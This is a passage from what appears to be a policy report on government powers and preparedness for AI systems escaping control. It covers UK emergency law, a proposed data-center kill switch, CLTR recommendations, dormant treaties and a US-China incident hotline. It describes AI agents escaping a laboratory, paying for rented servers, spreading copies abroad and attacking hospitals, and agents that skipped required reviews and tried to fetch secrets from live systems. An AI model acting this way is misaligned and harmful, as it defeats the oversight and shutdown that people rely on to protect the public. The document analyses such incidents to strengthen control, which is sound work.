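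If ministers could show this, the regulations could require the data center to preserve one copy for investigators, wipe the eight machines and hand over the records of the account that rented them. They could also ban anyone in Britain from running the model. No American official could clearly order all of this under federal law in 2026.

It is much less clear that ministers could direct the developer in California. Parliament can make laws about conduct abroad, and emergency regulations can do what an act can do, so a minister could try to write such an order. But the act requires regulations to specify the parts or regions of the United Kingdom where they take effect. It lets them cover the surrounding sea and continental shelf but does not mention foreign countries, so a court might conclude that the powers stop there. American courts also do not generally enforce other countries' criminal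 penalties, so the threat of three months in a British prison would do little to deter an executive who had no plans to visit Britain.

Ministers would have more influence over a company with staff in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an order to staff there could stop a model running on American servers if they had the necessary access. OpenAI and Anthropic also have London offices, but the staff on duty there might not be able to shut a model down.

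The Communications Act 2003 would help even less. It lets ministers, acting through the regulator Ofcom, suspend a communications network or service to protect public safety. As under the US Communications Act of 1934, officials could disconnect a building but could not order anyone to stop an AI agent running there.

The more serious problem with the Civil Contingencies Act is that ministers can use its emergency powers only once an emergency has begun. They could order a data center to shut down one customer's machines within the hour, but they could not use those powers to make the operator label the machines or practice the shutdown beforehand. Officials would also have to draft the regulations overnight, though they could fix this second problem without Parliament by drafting them now.

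### What the National Risk Register leaves out

The National Risk Register helps officials decide which emergencies are worth planning for. It is the public version of a classified assessment, and it describes a reasonable worst case for each sudden danger, rating likelihood and impact on separate five-step scales. Local planners use it to choose what to prepare for, and a government department takes the lead on each risk.

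The 2023 edition of the National Risk Register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden event. Its examples were misinformation and damage to economic competitiveness. The January 2025 edition covers sudden dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks on infrastructure, but has no separate entry for loss of control over AI.

The government had considered the danger elsewhere, in a discussion paper on frontier AI published before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its section on loss of control covered both people gradually handing over decisions to AI systems and AI systems actively reducing human control. Officials therefore knew about the risk but did not include it in the public risk register used for emergency planning. They may have had a technical reason, since an entry needs a specific scenario and an estimate of its likelihood, and experts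 disagree about both. The classified assessment may also contain more than the public register.

A rough calculation shows why the omission matters. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years is about 5.1 percent over five, the period the register generally uses for accidents. This would put human extinction in the 5 to 25 percent band, alongside a pandemic. Hubinger was giving a personal opinion, and the government's assessors might reasonably choose a far lower number. But even if they divided it by 50, to about 0.1 percent, the risk would still fit in the register's lowest band, which exists for rare disasters, so the register should include it and give a range to reflect the uncertainty.

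An entry in the national risk register would require a department to write a plan and would give Slough's council a scenario to work from, but it would not create new powers. The choice of department is less obvious than it was, because the one that proposed the government's main cybersecurity bill no longer exists, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, which should make it easier to reach someone senior in a crisis.

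### From a risk framework to emergency powers

Calls for Britain to prepare for AI risks predate the emergency proposals. In August 2023, CLTR and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for policymakers. According to CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023), the guide concluded that Britain was not resilient enough to the risks of AI.

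The guide sorts risks by when they arise: during design, training and testing; on first release; or over longer use. These stages are still useful for checking the scope of any emergency law. The models that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 were in testing, so a law that covers only released products would not cover them.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) then moved from describing risks to planning for failure. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes CLTR's Jess Whittlestone and Tommy Shaffer Shane as accepting that AI models "could be widely proliferated within a few years". They wanted the government to "anticipate, prevent, prepare and respond". Shaffer Shane later structured his report *Preparing for AI security incidents*, which CLTR lists under September 30, 2025, around those four verbs. CLTR had already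 proposed an incident reporting system in 2024.

The report contains 34 proposals for the government's long-delayed AI bill, according to the magazine TIME. Gevao sets out the four objectives:

- **Anticipation:** the government gets access to information about frontier AI threats, so that it can assess risks and plan for particular scenarios.
- **Prevention:** government and companies take proportionate measures against known threats.
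- **Preparation:** officials regularly test and improve a response by the whole of society, with leading AI companies taking part.
- **Response:** ministers have strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly in an acute incident.

CLTR wants ministers to have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. If an AI agent attacked a power station, for instance, ministers might first demand the developer's logs, then order the developer to suspend the agent's account. If that failed, they might cut off British users' access to the model.

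CLTR's framework is modelled on the government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy, which has four slightly different headings: understand, prevent, detect and respond. CLTR has no separate heading for detection. Its proposed duty to report serious incidents would partly make up for this, but detection deserved its own heading because slow detection caused most of the delay in the Hugging Face breach.

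Shaffer Shane presents preparedness as a way around a political problem. Britain wants AI investment and good relations with Washington, which dislikes the European Union's regulation of individual models. CLTR therefore proposes preparing for the consequences of AI models instead of regulating the models themselves. Shaffer Shane told TIME that this means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". The approach is realistic for a country that hosts few frontier developers, and it works well for dangers that build up after release, such as attacks on hospitals. It offers less against an unreleased model that escapes from an American laboratory, because British officials might not hear of the escape until the model had entered one of their networks.

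CLTR's report says that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". That seems too strong for data centers and companies inside Britain, given how much the Civil Contingencies Act allows. It is fair with regard to foreign developers, and the government also lacks any power to make companies prepare. Shaffer Shane says more carefully that officials would be "scrambling to find levers" in 20- or 50-year-old laws when they needed action within hours. An untested law would be a poor basis for such urgent action, even if it eventually proved broad enough.

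### Sobel's power to shut down data centers

The AI bill had still not appeared in 2026, so members of Parliament tried to add emergency powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill extends these rules to data centers, IT service providers and designated "critical suppliers", and that many of the changes will need further regulations to take effect.

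Alex Sobel, a Labour MP for Leeds, proposed the amendment, new clause 12. Eleven other MPs from several parties, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, sponsored it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that ControlAI, a group campaigning for stricter AI regulation, backed it.

Sobel (2026) told colleagues in the June 2 debate *Preparedness for National Emergencies* that there is "no big red button" for a data center that endangers the public. He said his amendment would cover AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centers, and that ministers could use it when there was enough evidence that things would go wrong, but the amendment's wording supports only part of this.

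The text in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) says that regulations "may" give the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system that it uses or deploys. Passing the amendment would therefore not create the button. A minister would still have to write the regulations. The power would apply in an "AI security or operational emergency", which requires reasonable grounds to believe three things:

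- there is a security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system;
- an AI system used or deployed by a data center caused it or contributed to it;
- it has a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The first condition means that something must already have gone wrong, although the catastrophe may still lie ahead. The second is a bigger obstacle because the amendment defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A superintelligent model still in training is available to neither, so the power would not cover it. Computer Weekly reports that ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote on X that the amendment would help if somebody were developing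 such a system on British soil. As drafted, it probably wouldn't, but deleting the definition would fix this.

The amendment would also be hard to apply to the eight copies in Slough. The agent paid for its servers through an authorized account, so there may be no compromise, and its developer may never have released it. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 might allow ministers to act sooner than the amendment would, even though the amendment was written for AI.

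The amendment is better on preparation. Regulations would have to require operators of AI data centers to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give the minister a secure way to contact them, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would also have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. These duties cover data centers used for training, even though the shutdown power mostly does not. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require emergency exercises.

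The enforcement provisions don't expressly make it an offense to refuse the shutdown order. It would be an offense to break the rules on equipment, communications, exercises and reopening, and officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves if they reasonably believed that somebody was committing that offense or might be about to. An operator that followed those rules could therefore refuse to shut down without committing the offense, unless the regulations had added a duty to obey the order.

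The right to apply to the High Court has a similar gap. Officials who took enforcement action would have to give the operator written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and tell it that it could apply to the court. This notice would come after the action, although Computer Weekly's account suggests that operators would get as much warning as possible. The judge could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation. An operator that obeyed the order would be treated worse than one that defied it, because it would have no stated right to apply or to seek compensation. It would have to seek ordinary judicial review, as would an AI developer whose model went offline.

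| | Civil Contingencies Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister in a hurry | The Secretary of State, legally any of the ministers with that title |
| On what trigger? | A threat of serious damage, whatever the cause | An existing compromise involving AI, with a catastrophic risk |
| What does Parliament do? | Approves the regulations within seven days or they lapse | Receives a report within seven days, and probably holds a debate |
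| When does it end? | After 30 days, unless ministers make new regulations | No fixed limit |
| What must happen beforehand? | Planning by public services and cooperation from utilities, but nothing from data centers | Equipment, secure communications and exercises at data centers |

Sobel's amendment and the older act would work well together. Ministers could adopt the amendment's preparation duties and issue the order under the older act, which requires votes and sets time limits.

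The amendment would also require a report to Parliament every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems that can "escape human oversight". These reports would give Parliament the official assessment of loss of control that the risk register lacks. They would cost almost nothing, and the government could publish them without the amendment.

ControlAI wants to go much further. Its draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. Some members may have feared that the emergency power was a first step toward a ban, but it has to be judged on its own wording, and a minister could use it only after a compromise.

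### The government's answer

The House of Commons debated Sobel's clause along with many others on June 16, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The clause evidently did not enter the bill, since Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September. He said ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown".

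On September 11 the government rejected the idea. A spokesperson told LBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access to models in the United Kingdom would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies have a clear responsibility to make safe products, and cited the work of AISI and the bill's new protections for essential services.

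All of this is true, but it addresses a broader proposal than the one before Parliament, since nobody had asked ministers to turn off AI everywhere. If an agent in a Slough data center is attacking a hospital in Leeds, stopping it protects the hospital whatever happens in California. The government's position was also less firm than it sounded. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Those powers are close to the ones that CLTR had proposed and that the spokesperson said would not prevent misuse elsewhere.

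The government announced on October 12 that it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) adds that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and that the government would look at how to identify and report near misses.

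In February Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, proposed that incident reports should say whether an autonomous or adaptive system had failed in a new way, even if somebody had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). In March a member asked whether the bill would capture such failures. Narayan replied that essential services would have to report more forms of harmful cyber incident (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That would not cover near misses, which do no harm. An amendment in June would have required technical information about incidents involving machine learning to be sent to AISI within 72 hours.

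The government proposed its own AI clause on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and further regulations to follow. Miller, in *Cyber security*, explains that the clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Such language is notable in a British bill. But Miller reports that on November 24 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked the minister what sort of incident the clause would cover, and he suggested he might need to reply by letter.

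Miller, whose company sells monitoring for AI agents, objects that businesses can't lose oversight they never had, and that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. He has a commercial interest, but he is right about near misses. His company's own agents skipped required reviews, and one tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defenses stopped it. The bill would not have required anyone to report that.

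The clause is about learning from incidents. Clement-Jones's proposed shutdown power appears to have failed, as Sobel's did. Lord Tarassenko's proposals to give AISI statutory powers would have addressed its dependence on developers' goodwill. Lord Birt wanted a single cyber regulator, which Mondaq says the government opposed.

The Prime Minister sounded more alarmed than his government's bill would suggest. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he told a Commons committee at the end of November that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He wanted countries to agree on several guardrails, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". To meet that standard at home, Britain would probably have to decide who steps in and under what power.

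Exercises would be an easier start, because ministers need no new law to hold them. CLTR wants regular ones with AI companies, and Sobel's amendment would have required them at data centers. In autumn 2025 Britain rehearsed for a pandemic in a large national exercise called Pegasus, but there seems to have been no public equivalent for a loss of control over AI. Such an exercise could start with the eight servers in Slough and measure how long lawyers take to produce regulations that a data center manager could follow.

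### Reach, existing law and investment

Limited jurisdiction is the most serious practical problem for every British proposal. In March, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, acknowledged that proposed offenses for dangerous chatbots would not reach overseas companies, de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote*. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain should also stop relying on foreign technology firms. He would benefit if it did, but the American order that shut down two Anthropic models worldwide in June showed that a foreign government can already remove British users' access, while Britain has no similar power over the developer.

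Sobel's approach partly avoids the problem because a data center cannot leave the country. Greater London is Europe's largest data center market, and a foreign company that owns a building in Slough has staff and property within reach of a British court. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article, explains that under the government's October clause, an AI developer based anywhere could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data center uses its model. In Smith's account, ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalize it if it refused. This sounds much wider than the power Miller describes, and the later regulations will presumably determine which account is more accurate. A developer could still escape by giving up its British customers, so the strength of the power depends on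 how much the British market matters to that developer.

Another argument is that ministers already have enough power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and that the cyber bill itself has a part on directions for national security purposes. This argument is fairly strong for orders concerning a building in Britain, and supporters of a kill switch tend to ignore it. But it fails on preparation, because neither the act's emergency powers nor a direction issued during a crisis would make an unlabeled server easier to find.

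Smith worries mainly that more regulation will drive AI away. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain had no general AI law at the time, so emergency powers cannot have caused its 7 percent. The four-point gap with the European Union is perhaps a rough guide to how many more releases a full set of AI rules might delay or block, though the two markets differ in other ways. A power that ministers might never use should have a smaller effect. The extra equipment and exercises would cost data center operators some money, as fire drills already do.

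Investors might reasonably worry more about an order to close a whole data center, which would cut off every customer in it, and the government should too. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, told the Commons that about 55 percent of central government organizations have over 60 percent of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American companies. A minister who shut down the wrong data center could also take a government department offline. Any British power should therefore require operators to be able to isolate one customer's machines, and should let ministers close the whole data center only if that fails.

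## Coordination between governments

A government can stop an escaped AI system only if it can reach the people and machines involved, and these may be in several countries. Suppose a California company loses control of an agent, a copy ends up on rented servers in Malaysia, and that copy breaks into hospitals in Australia. American officials can question the engineers who know the model, but have little power over the servers unless an American company owns them. Malaysian police can enter the data center, but won't know which customer's machines to look for. Australian officials have the evidence of harm, but can do little except disconnect the hospitals. The copy could keep running even if all three governments followed their own plans perfectly.

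Australia has already had a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's agents got into a Medicare portal, and the company took 84 days to tell the government. Developers also rent hardware abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that new US chip restrictions in November covered overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

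### What RAND and CNAS recommend

RAND calls for international coordination in general terms but does not say who should organize it. Vermeer advises planning with other countries for quick local shutdowns, which is closer to what would be needed in the Malaysian case. Players in RAND's crisis exercise asked for a private channel to China.

Egan and colleagues want Washington to harmonize its policies on AI risks with allies and partners, but their proposal for working with adversaries covers only best practices for incident response. This is a modest request, since two governments could compare methods of isolating a data center without promising to warn each other about anything. It was probably realistic in November 2025, but the Malaysian police would not have learned where to look from shared best practices.

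### Chatham House's dormant agreements

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree on much before a crisis. The United States sees no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. A crisis, including a loss of control, might briefly make agreement possible, and governments would then need a text ready to sign.

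Some think-tank researchers propose drafting agreements between governments in advance and leaving them dormant. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016 as a precedent. It phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, and an American-led draft had existed for years before enough countries supported it.

According to Chatham House, a dormant agreement needs a fixed core that covers its scope, main obligations and wording. It should also have separate parts, so that governments can use those that suit the crisis. The officials who carry it out should be ready to use existing means of enforcement. Governments would agree on "red lines", or unacceptable risks, and crossing one would activate certain protocols.

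In the Malaysian case, activation might work like this:

1. Before any crisis, the three governments draft separate parts on warnings, evidence and shutdowns. They agree on a red line, such as a developer being unable to account for every copy of a model's weights.
2. The California company reports a missing copy, and CAISI tells the other two governments that the developer has crossed the line.
3. The warning protocol takes effect at once, and the developer's list of suspicious accounts goes to Malaysia.
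4. Ministers choose the parts of the draft they need, settle whatever it left open and approve it.
5. Malaysian officials use their own law to make the data center preserve one copy as evidence and wipe the machines.

The fourth step is the most likely to fail. Chatham House would make drafting easier by postponing hard questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until after governments approve the agreement. In this case, officials would have to decide within the first few hours who compensates the data center's other customers, whether American engineers may examine a server in Malaysia, and what happens if Malaysia refuses. The proposal also leaves open who decides whether somebody has crossed a red line, which the developer might dispute.

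The Kigali Amendment is also a poor precedent for speed, because it took effect more than two years after countries adopted it. A dormant treaty therefore looks better suited to writing rules after a crisis, which is the paper's main subject, than to stopping an agent during one. Governments could improve it by settling the hard questions in advance for a few easy steps. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already does something similar by requiring members to keep a contact point available around the clock and allowing them to ask each other to preserve computer data quickly. However, the convention deals with criminal investigations, and an escaped agent may not have committed a crime.

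### Faster routes between officials and experts

Some of the other proposals would take effect sooner, because international bodies can write crisis protocols within their existing mandates, without waiting for a treaty. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The UN's technology office could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. Neither body could give orders to a Malaysian data center, but either could help officials find the right counterpart.

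Technical networks would probably be more useful in the first hours. During the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, experts in different countries could work together outside normal diplomacy. For AI, the paper proposes teams that would diagnose the threat and help with the response. Their members would come from the international network of AI safety institutes, which already test models together. The teams would start among allies that already share intelligence, or within groups such as the G7 or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The choice of group matters because Malaysia belongs to ASEAN but not to the G7.

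The paper also recommends diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, because large international meetings move too slowly for an emergency. Back-channels would matter most between rival governments, which are unlikely to put their experts on the same team.

### China's own emergency measures

China, the most important of those rivals for AI, has done some planning of its own. The fullest account in English is *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their 2025 paper on emergency measures for catastrophic AI risk. It describes existing rules but also interprets them and recommends new ones, so not everything in it is current policy.

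China's national emergency plan of February 2025 calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" in areas that include earthquakes and AI security. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilize people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. In September 2025, the national standards committee TC260 issued an emergency response guide for companies that provide generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs. That month, the committee also added preventing loss of control as a principle in its separate, non-binding governance framework.

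Zhang and colleagues infer from the emergency plan that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes with losses on the scale of a major natural disaster. This inference is plausible because the governance framework explicitly mentions loss of control, but the plan's list alone is weak evidence for it, since officials could have been thinking of fraud or fake videos.

The paper also argues that registration and assessment provide a basis for emergency preparedness. The assessments let regulators examine a model before its public release. However, providers have to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reliable, among other things, and a model could meet those standards and still be able to copy itself to another server. The paper accepts that the current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. The rules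 also apply only to services offered to the public, so a dangerous model that a company used only internally could escape assessment, as it could in the United States.

The paper recommends capability tests and planned thresholds to Chinese regulators, but these are not current policy. Some of the groundwork exists. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, including loss of control.

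The four severity levels may be the most useful part of the Chinese system for a foreign official, but they may also confuse. Chinese emergency plans usually call the most serious response Level 1, while the American cyber scale calls its worst incidents Level 5. An official who passed on only the number could badly mislead the other side about how serious an incident was.

### The US-China incident channel

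US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first AI dialogue between their governments in September 2026, during trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. On September 21, ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, the two sides had agreed to open a hotline for AI security incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi confirmed the plan in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", while Beijing calls it AI and says "in November 2026". These minor differences matter less than what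 both announcements leave out.

| Question | What the two governments had said by late November |
|---|---|
| Who calls whom? | Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither government had named the people who would answer a warning |
| On what trigger? | An "incident", with no public definition |
| Under what power? | None needed to send a warning, but neither side had publicly promised to act on one |
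| Within what time? | Bessent wanted prompt warnings, without a stated deadline |
| With what money and staff? | Not stated |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what happens after an alert. If the Treasury received the alert because its secretary leads the talks, an official there would have to contact CAISI, CISA and the developer before anyone could act. A permanent desk at the National Security Council would be quicker.

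Chinese commentators have asked for many of the missing details. In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a state-media account wanted the November US-China talks to define a serious loss of control and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if either side fails to report. The agenda is sensible, although penalties would be hard to agree on and could discourage honest reports.

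The channel avoids both obstacles that Wilkinson and colleagues identified, because it does not restrict American companies or let inspectors see Chinese weights. It could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding in which one government mistakes runaway agents in its infrastructure for a deliberate attack by the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that no such attack was under way.

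The July breach suggests how difficult that would be. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have called on July 13. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, so for a week American officials could truthfully have said they knew of no American role. Beijing might later have taken that answer for a lie. A better answer would have been that Washington did not know yet and was asking every major developer to check its logs. The hotline's usefulness therefore depends on how quickly each government can get answers from its own companies.

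A government that had ordered an attack could falsely blame a runaway agent. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, so American officials would probably want more than a denial. Network addresses and connection times would help them check the claim without revealing how the model works. The most convincing evidence would be the attack stopping soon after the call, but a government that has lost control of an agent may be unable to stop it.

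A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue between the two countries is part of their trade talks, so a dispute over chips could interrupt it. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November chip restrictions. Technical staff could keep the channel separate from such disputes by exchanging routine test messages, as operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline have done every hour.

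### Whether the November exchange took place

On October 8, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not say when the China-US AI dialogue would first meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later gave the date as November 27.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included this. The understanding is useful for preventing a war started by a machine, but it doesn't provide staff for the incident channel.

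On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. It is unclear whether the November 27 meeting took place, whether either government has used the channel, or whether anyone was available to answer it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least have named the two offices that would answer calls.

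## What the United States and Britain adopted, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had passed a law written to let officials shut down an AI system that had escaped control. Both governments had acted on some of the institutes' other recommendations, usually in a weaker form.

In the table, "promised" means that a government or company has made a commitment that is not legally binding, and "partly adopted" means that an important part of the recommendation is still missing.

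| Recommendation | Proposer and date | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning center for AI threats | Harris and colleagues, March 2024 | Partly adopted: CAISI tests models, but no office watches for a loss of control | Partly adopted: AISI tests models and funded a prototype observatory |
| Compulsory sharing of safety test results | Egan and colleagues, November 2025, as a fallback | Reversed: a 2023 duty ended in January 2025 | Not adopted: sharing is voluntary |
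| Mandatory incident reporting | CLTR and Ortega, 2025 | Not adopted nationally, though some states have laws | Not adopted: a narrower clause was before Parliament |
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Promised, but with private evaluators | Not adopted |
| A well-funded testing institute | Egan and colleagues, November 2025 | Not adopted: CAISI has about a sixth of the proposed budget | Adopted in 2023 |
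| AI-ISAC | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Promised, but apparently not open | Not adopted: no public equivalent |
| Response playbooks that cover AI | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Partly adopted: voluntary practices for developers | Promised: officials were working on it in October 2026 |
| Regular exercises | CLTR, September 2025; Egan and colleagues, November 2025 | Partly adopted: two in 2024 and more planned | Not adopted in public |
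| Shared definition and emergency threshold | Somani and colleagues, July 2025 | Partly adopted: a definition but no threshold | Not adopted |
| Standing group to coordinate agencies | Egan and colleagues, November 2025 | Partly adopted, under different leaders | Not adopted in public |
| Official review after incidents | Egan and colleagues, November 2025 | Not adopted | Promised: a clause was before Parliament |
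| Whistleblower protection for AI staff | Egan and colleagues, November 2025 | Not adopted nationally | Not adopted: only general employment law applies |
| Power to order a halt | CLTR, September 2025, for Britain | Not adopted: bills pending | Not adopted: the government rejected it |

The United States adopted none of the 13 proposals in full. Britain fully adopted only one, a testing institute, which it set up two years before CNAS called for a larger American one. Both governments made the most progress on measures that needed no vote, such as guidance and committees. Neither has announced a regular series of exercises, though these also need no vote and cost little.

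### The 2023 order and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe their training plans, their protections for the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests.

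The reports showed officials which companies were building the most powerful models, which would be useful to know before an emergency. Companies were not required to report an escape, so the government would not have learned of the Hugging Face breach through the reporting requirement alone. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

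Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. Three days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The AI Safety Institute continued after the revocation, although the Biden administration had announced it in the same week as the order.

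### CAISI's two new names

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a break with regulation imposed in the name of national security. CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government for testing. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with examples that included hacking and biological and chemical weapons but not loss of control.

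The second change came after Trump ordered agencies on September 29, 2026, to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The center's work has moved back toward loss of control, although its name now has less to do with the subject. But it has little money. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. Kornbluh campaigns for AI regulation, but her figure is plausible because it is at the bottom of the range that CNAS gave for 2025.

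### A partial return to testing

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified benchmarking of frontier models and led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The order (Federal Register, 2026) makes it federal policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector", and companies take part voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, though they might have been less supportive of a requirement to hand over unreleased models.

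That month Trump also signed a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the systems these agencies use must be "robust, steerable, controllable". The president can enforce this without a new law, because he can order the Pentagon to stop using its own software. Enforcing such a requirement on private companies would be harder, and the memorandum does not settle how to do it.

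### The White House Accord

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They agreed to have internal controls, a board committee, an outside auditor or evaluator, and regular discussions of safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody could enforce it in court.

Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the three largest American cloud services, were not among the six. In the case of the 40 escaped copies, they would probably be among the first companies officials needed to call.

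Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the administration might let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, which can fine and expel members. A similar body could make the accord enforceable if developers had to join it. Otherwise, a developer could leave when the rules became inconvenient.

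### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as an outside participant.

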